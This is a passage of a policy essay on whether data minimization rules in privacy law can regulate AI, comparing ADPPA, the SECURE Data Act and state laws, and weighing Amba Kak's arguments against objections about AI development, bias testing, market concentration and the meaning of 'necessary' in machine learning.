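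Maryland passed a law in 2024 that resembles what Kak wanted. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Companies may collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and they may not sell it. The law is less strict about later uses of ordinary data, which may also be lawful if they are compatible with purposes the company has disclosed.

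The next major federal attempt was the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, or SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on April 21, 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, it grew out of a working group that the committee's Republican chair had set up in February 2025.

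### Requested service or disclosed purpose

ADPPA and the SECURE Data Act contain very different data minimization rules. ADPPA would have limited a firm to data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the specific product or service a person requested, or to serve a permitted purpose listed in the bill. The SECURE Data Act would limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose the firm itself chooses and discloses to the consumer.

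Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord about mold and mentions a child's asthma diagnosis. The company wants to keep the conversation and train its next model on it. Under a requested-service rule, the company may process the text to write the letter, but it would need an exception to train on it, because writing the letter doesn't require training another model. Under a disclosed-purpose rule, the company can say in its privacy notice that it uses conversations to develop AI models. The law then measures necessity against that purpose too, and the company can argue that nearly every conversation is useful for training.

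The SECURE Data Act would also restrict secondary use by requiring a firm to get consent before processing data for a purpose that is neither reasonably necessary for nor compatible with the disclosed one. This would matter if the company had never mentioned training, but a careful lawyer can avoid the problem by adding a sentence about training to the notice. The bill separately requires consent for sensitive data, including data that reveals a health diagnosis, so the mention of asthma might seem to protect this conversation.

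An exemption may remove even that protection. Nothing in the SECURE Data Act would restrict a firm's ability to collect, use or keep personal data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology." A court might decide that training a commercial model is not internal research, but if it does count, the exemption appears to override both the consent requirement and the right to delete. The right to opt out would not help, because it covers only targeted advertising, the sale of data and fully automated decisions about healthcare, housing or jobs.

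ADPPA also had a product-improvement exception, which weakens Kak's use of the bill as a model. It would have let a firm use lawfully collected data to develop or enhance the product it had collected the data for. The chatbot company could have argued that the next version of its model was an enhancement of the same product. It would have had a harder time justifying the use of that data for an unrelated advertising system. The exception in the SECURE Data Act is broader because it covers "a product", not just the one the person was using.

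Neither bill would have restricted most web scraping, because both exclude publicly available information. In the SECURE Data Act, this includes anything a business reasonably believes a person lawfully made available to the public, unless that person restricted it to a specific audience. Many state privacy laws define the term in the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*. The GDPR has no such general exclusion, which is partly why Italy could question how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

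The House bill would also make the Clearview case hard to repeat. Its definition of biometric data excludes photographs and, on a natural reading, data generated from them, which would include Clearview's faceprints. The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, which probably includes the Illinois law. It does not count people acting as employees as "consumers", so it would not cover the workplace surveillance that worries Kak. A case like the Alexa one could still be brought, because the bill preserves the federal children's privacy law.

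### The June 2026 hearing

A House subcommittee heard testimony on the SECURE Data Act on June 3, 2026. Republicans argued that it would give businesses one national standard and protect people in states without their own privacy law, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Twenty-two states had such laws, so residents of the other 28 would gain some new rights. Supporters also say that the bill's minimization clause is not unusual. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act* argues that the clause mirrors what Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut and several other states already require.

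The point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the common standard is weak. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the subcommittee that the bill was a step back from earlier bipartisan ones, because firms could go on using data however they liked as long as they said so in a privacy policy. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn’t It* also objects to letting companies decide which purposes are permissible. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would stop Maryland from ensuring that companies do not sell residents' sensitive information.

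Some Republicans had doubts as well. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get permission before they share people's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through policies and clicks "yes." His admission gives some support to Kak's position, since a disclosed-purpose rule depends on notices that even a legislator often doesn't read.

LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists the bill as still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and no sign of a committee vote had appeared by early December 2026.

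### Kak's position in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 AI Now joined other groups in a report that called for a ban on surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. The report also called for a ban on setting wages this way. The proposal applies the bright-line approach of 2023 to one use of data, and it avoids the difficulty with disclosed purposes. If a pharmacy's app announced that it used customers' locations to personalize prices, a disclosed-purpose law might let it collect them and charge more to someone who had just left an emergency room. A flat ban would prohibit that pricing even if the app had announced it.

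In the Senate hearing, Kak had already warned that the cost of running AI models would push companies toward predatory ways of making money, and perhaps back to surveillance-based advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, which supports her warning about advertising, though chatbot ads need not involve tracking people across other services.

Kak argued for regulation again in August 2026, after Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle claims by prosecutors from 47 states and other jurisdictions that it had knowingly designed addictive products harmful to children. She called the settlement "the least they can do", according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). She said that fines and lawsuits come only after the harm, and that the country needs "rules that go to the root cause of the business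 model." Two years earlier, she had similarly told senators, in discussing the Alexa case, that they could not rely on one-off enforcement.

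## Objections to data minimization as AI regulation

Few of Kak's opponents reject privacy law altogether. Most of the serious criticism is about putting strict data minimization in it. Morgan Reed, president of ACT (the App Association), a trade group for app developers, testified beside Kak in the Senate in July 2024. He told the committee that the United States "absolutely needs" a federal privacy law, but he objected to including strict data minimization.

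### The cost to AI development

The fullest version of this objection comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank inside the law firm Hunton. Its funding comes from the firm, more than 85 member companies, and public and private bodies that hire it for projects. Many such companies would have to obey a strict data minimization rule, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

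CIPL argues that developers often cannot know in advance which data will matter. For example, old patient records may reveal an early sign of a disease that nobody was looking for when the patients were treated. Researchers could not find that sign if the hospital had deleted everything it no longer needed for treatment. CIPL therefore wants regulators to interpret "necessary" flexibly, above all in pre-training, when a model learns from a large and varied body of material. It would also let companies reuse data for "socially valuable innovation", with safeguards.

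Reed made a similar point on behalf of small companies. He argued that AI is useful because it finds things people were not looking for, so the purpose of the data changes after collection. He would reverse the default in Kak's proposal and let companies process data unless the law listed the activity as likely to do concrete harm. He would count damaged reputations and unwarranted intrusion as harm.

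Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, objected on economic grounds. He said the American and EU economies were roughly equal in 1993 and that the American one is now nearly 50% larger, partly because Washington left the internet alone. This comparison is weak evidence about data minimization. The EU's total no longer includes Britain, and the GDPR has applied only since 2018, although the EU had an earlier data protection directive.

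The most detailed reply comes from the Stanford scholars who wrote to the FTC in 2022, as individuals and not for their university, rather than from Kak. Their full comment, Stanford HAI's *Response to the Request for Comments on Trade Regulation Rule* (2022), cites several studies in which data-driven systems performed as well with less data. It also lists ways to build a model while exposing less personal data. A developer can drop variables that add nothing to the predictions, or use federated learning, in which a model trains on people's own devices and only the resulting adjustments go back to the company.

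The scholars admit that researchers had tried many of these techniques only in laboratory settings, under simplified assumptions. They submitted the comment nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their evidence holds for recommendation systems and models that sort or score people, but it doesn't establish that a company could build a leading language model under the same limits.

Kak disputes the premise, and asked senators whether "reckless growth by a handful of surveillance monopolies" was really innovation. That does not answer CIPL's hospital example, but her written answers after the hearing come closer. She wrote that developers should include sensitive data only where strictly necessary. Since they cannot guarantee that a language model won't leak what it learned, she added, they should either keep such data out of training or hold back the release. A cancer-detection model could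 presumably still learn from scans under this standard, so Kak may be closer to CIPL on medical research than her rhetoric suggests.

The main disagreement is about whether companies in general should be able to keep data in case it becomes useful. CIPL says that companies should not collect data merely because it would be nice to have. But if data that seem irrelevant today may prove essential tomorrow, companies could justify keeping almost anything. An exception for medical research would preserve old patient records without letting an email provider keep everyone's messages for some future model. It would still prevent some useful commercial products that depend on data nobody knew they would need. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much would be lost.

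### Bias testing and sensitive data

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House task force on AI in June 2024 that minimization rules could make AI less fair. She argued that larger and more diverse datasets reduce algorithmic bias, and that sensitive information can make medical models more accurate (Huddleston, 2024). CIPL applies the argument to hiring, where a company may need data on applicants' race and sex to make sure its software does not discriminate.

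The best-known example is a study that Kak cites as evidence of bias, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), which examined software that selected patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs without using race. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the software scored them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could find the problem only because they had the patients' race and detailed medical records. A strict rule that removed race from the hospital's files would have left the bias in place and made it harder to detect.

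Kak answers the claim that more data means less bias by citing research in which harmful stereotypes increased as developers trained models on larger datasets. That research concerned material scraped from the web, whereas Huddleston meant datasets that represent people better. Both can be right, because adding random web pages is very different from adding patients from a group underrepresented in the data.

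This does not solve the problem of testing, and one of Kak's proposals makes it more pressing. In a written answer to Senator Raphael Warnock, she said that whoever operates an AI system should have to prove that it does not discriminate. A lender can hardly prove this without knowing, or at least estimating, its applicants' race.

The usual solution is an exemption. Stanford HAI reports that Access Now, a digital rights group, has proposed that minimization laws let organizations collect data on protected groups for civil rights testing. The EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, contains a similar exception for high-risk systems. A provider may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data afterward.

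Such an exemption can be quite narrow, because testing takes much less data than training. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women. By a standard statistical calculation, a sample of about 390 people from each group gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, so the employer does not need to know the sex of every applicant. An outside body could hold the information so that the employer never sees it, which some of the researchers cited in the Stanford comment prefer. Detecting smaller gaps would require a larger sample, which may be impossible to assemble for small groups.

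So an exemption mostly answers the objection as far as testing goes. But CIPL also wants developers to be allowed to train hiring models on data about race and sex, which the exemption would not permit. The exemption also doesn't address another concern the Stanford scholars raise, that when a model loses a little accuracy because it has less data, the loss is likely to fall more heavily on groups that make up a small part of the data.

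### Large and small firms

Reed told senators that the companies best able to handle complicated rules are those with the most lawyers. He cited Google's own statement that it had spent "hundreds of years of human time" preparing for the GDPR. A large company that already has its customers' data and their permission to use it can also accept new rules cheerfully, he said, because "we have already got it." (Reed speaks for small developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of his association's funding came from Apple.)

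Two studies of the GDPR support him. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for purposes like advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share.

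Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. In a hypothetical market with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the total is 3,000. If the smallest company disappears and the others gain none of its customers, their shares still rise to about 44%, 33% and 22%, and the total rises 19%, to about 3,580. In the actual study, the overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising vendors.

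Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied small developers more directly in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have depended on data that people would not knowingly have given them, so not every exit was necessarily harmful. But it is hard to dismiss the drop in new apps for the same reason.

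In one of her two replies, Kak told Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, that bills such as ADPPA and APRA scale their duties to a company's size. Reed considered APRA's exemption for many small businesses a trap. He feared that an exempt company would lose the protection of a single national rule and face a different law in every state. He preferred duties that grow with the company, along with approved compliance programs. Congress could fix this problem through better drafting, and the two witnesses wanted much the same thing on scaling.

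Kak's other reply is that minimization should restrict first-party data too. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured a market of third parties, in which a website can reduce its risk by dropping an unfamiliar vendor and keeping Google. But a rule that stopped Google from reusing data across its own services would restrict Google in a way that it would not restrict a small vendor. It would also weaken Reed's point about companies that "already got it", since permission buried in old terms of service would no longer be enough.

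Such a rule would probably reduce the advantage of the largest firms, but no comparable study shows this. Lawyers and record-keeping would still be hardest for small companies to afford. Big firms would also keep what their models had already learned from the data, unless the law also covered those models. The GDPR studies are therefore good evidence against copying the GDPR but much weaker evidence against Kak's version.

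### What "necessary" means in machine learning

A map app needs a phone's location to give directions, but machine learning rarely has such all-or-nothing data requirements. A model usually improves as it trains on more examples, but each additional example helps less than the one before. Engineers plot this as a learning curve, which shows the error rate against the amount of data.

Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraudulent payments, and the model's error rate, in percent, is 5 + 200/√*n*, where *n* is the number of customers whose records the bank uses. The 5 is the part of the error rate that more of this data cannot remove.

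| Customers in the training data | Error rate | Average fall in error per extra 10,000 customers, since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 9% | – |
| 10,000 | 7% | 2.67 points |
| 40,000 | 6% | 0.33 points |
| 160,000 | 5.5% | 0.04 points |
| 640,000 | 5.25% | 0.005 points |

The bank can truthfully say at every row that more data would improve the model. If "necessary" means "useful", the law never requires the bank to stop adding data. If "necessary" means that the model would fail without the data, the bank might have to stop at 2,500 customers and miss a lot of fraud.

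A stopping rule is a middle option. A regulator might tell the bank to stop once another 10,000 customers would reduce the error by less than 0.1 percentage points. On this curve, that happens at about 42,000 customers.

In *Learning To Limit Data Collection Via Scaling Laws*, Shabanian, Shanmugam and colleagues developed a method of this type. They treat the system's performance as the purpose of the data collection and base the limit on the slope of the performance curve. Because a system may improve at different rates early and late in the process, they fit separate curves to different stages. A company can use these curves to estimate how much additional data would improve the system before collecting it. They found the technique effective, but the outcome also depended on the system's starting data and on how it chose what to collect next.

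The method makes "necessary" measurable, but someone still has to choose the threshold. If the regulator in the example lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01 points, the bank could use about 210,000 customers' records, five times as many. The regulator cannot use mathematics to decide which threshold is right. Going from 160,000 customers to 640,000 reduces the error by only a quarter of a point, but that means 25,000 fewer mistakes over 10 million payments. An improvement of that size might justify the extra data for a cancer test but not for film recommendations.

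An average can also hide who benefits. Suppose a tenth of the bank's customers belong to a minority whose spending habits differ so much that the model has to learn about them separately, along the same curve. When the rule stops collection at 42,000, the error rate is about 6% for the majority and about 8% for the minority. Shabanian and colleagues saw hints of this tension between minimization and fairness in their results. A better rule would check the slope for each group, but that would again require sensitive data.

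Data minimization is even harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a chatbot has no single task on which to measure error. CIPL wants the law to treat training such a model as a separate purpose, and almost any text is relevant to a purpose that broad. But the useful test is whether the personal data is necessary, rather than the whole dataset. A developer could train two small models, one with users' private messages and one without, and compare them. If the difference is slight, it is hard to call the messages necessary. This comparison is consistent with CIPL's own five-step test, in which companies consider how reducing the dataset would affect results and whether "returns flatten" as they add more data.

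Regulators can also apply the word without a curve when the facts are clear enough. In a case CIPL describes, France's data protection authority refused a drug company's request for the records of every active patient at the medical centers in a prostate cancer research project. Most of those patients did not have the disease.

In *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning*, a survey of the research, Staab and colleagues (2025) conclude that different research communities use different terms and measures for closely related work on data minimization, which confuses the people who are supposed to apply it. They propose a common framework that covers where in the process to minimize data and against whom the data need protection. This should help engineers, but a court could not yet point to an accepted technical standard. Kak's preference for bright-line rules avoids this problem for the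 uses such rules ban, but not for cases where she allows sensitive data if "strictly necessary".

### AI beyond the reach of privacy law

Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, testified at the same House hearing as Kak in October 2023. He said that existing laws and regulators were "not an adequate match" for the misuse of AI and that Congress would need a comprehensive AI law in any case, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittee hearing dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*. Even a strict privacy statute governs only information about people, but much of the data that goes into a large model is not personal, and many of the problems the model can cause are unrelated to privacy.

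Developers' descriptions of their training data give this objection some support. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025) lists public and licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, and people's exchanges with its chatbot. Neither company gave proportions, so outsiders cannot tell how much a ban on using the personal data would matter.

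Still, both lists include first-party data, and companies have been trying to get more. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer chatbot whether it could train on their conversations. The setting was on by default, and the company would keep consenting users' data for five years. Purpose and storage limitation apply directly to this change. Cantwell warned at the Senate hearing that high-quality public data might run out as early as 2026, which would push companies toward private data. Synthetic data, meaning text or images that a model produces for training, may relieve that pressure, and CIPL recommends it as a way to comply with minimization. But the model that produces it may have been trained on personal data, so a strict rule would still apply to that model's training.

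Public text is a bigger gap, at least under the American bills, which exempt most of it. A law without that exemption can cover it. Kak told senators about Brazil's data protection authority, which had just barred Meta from training on its users' data, partly because of children's images. Once again, a regulator used a privacy law to stop an AI company quickly and then settled for notice and an opt-out, lifting the ban in August 2024 after Meta agreed to both.

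The FTC can require a company to delete models it has already trained, as well as the data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app, required the company to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. The settlement shows that a data law can apply to a finished model, but such an order would be much harder to give if the model had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the offending messages were a tiny part of its training data.

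Data minimization can do more once a model is in use. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who testified beside Kak, stressed that AI can infer intimate facts from ordinary ones, such as a pregnancy from a shopping cart. Limiting the data reduces what a company can infer. Calo thought it more effective to define sensitive data to include these inferences. Reed objected that health agencies need some of them, for example to find people who lack access to food or telemedicine. That seems a good reason to make an exception for such uses, but not to let retailers infer who is pregnant.

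The objection is strongest for harms that involve no personal data. Senator Jacky Rosen asked Kak how a privacy law would protect people from AI-enabled scams. Kak answered that the protection would be "structural", because limits on what companies collect and how they train would keep them from releasing misleading tools. This answer is not convincing, because a model can learn to write a persuasive fake letter from a bank without anyone's private data. Minimization might deprive the scammer of details about the victim, which would help somewhat, but the letter would be just as fluent. A chatbot can also give dangerous medical advice or help someone break into a computer network without having learned from private data.

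Kak does not rely on minimization alone, and she is open to new AI rules later. Her claim that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation" is true of systems that watch, score or profile people, but Leibowitz has the stronger argument about dangers that come from a model's capabilities.
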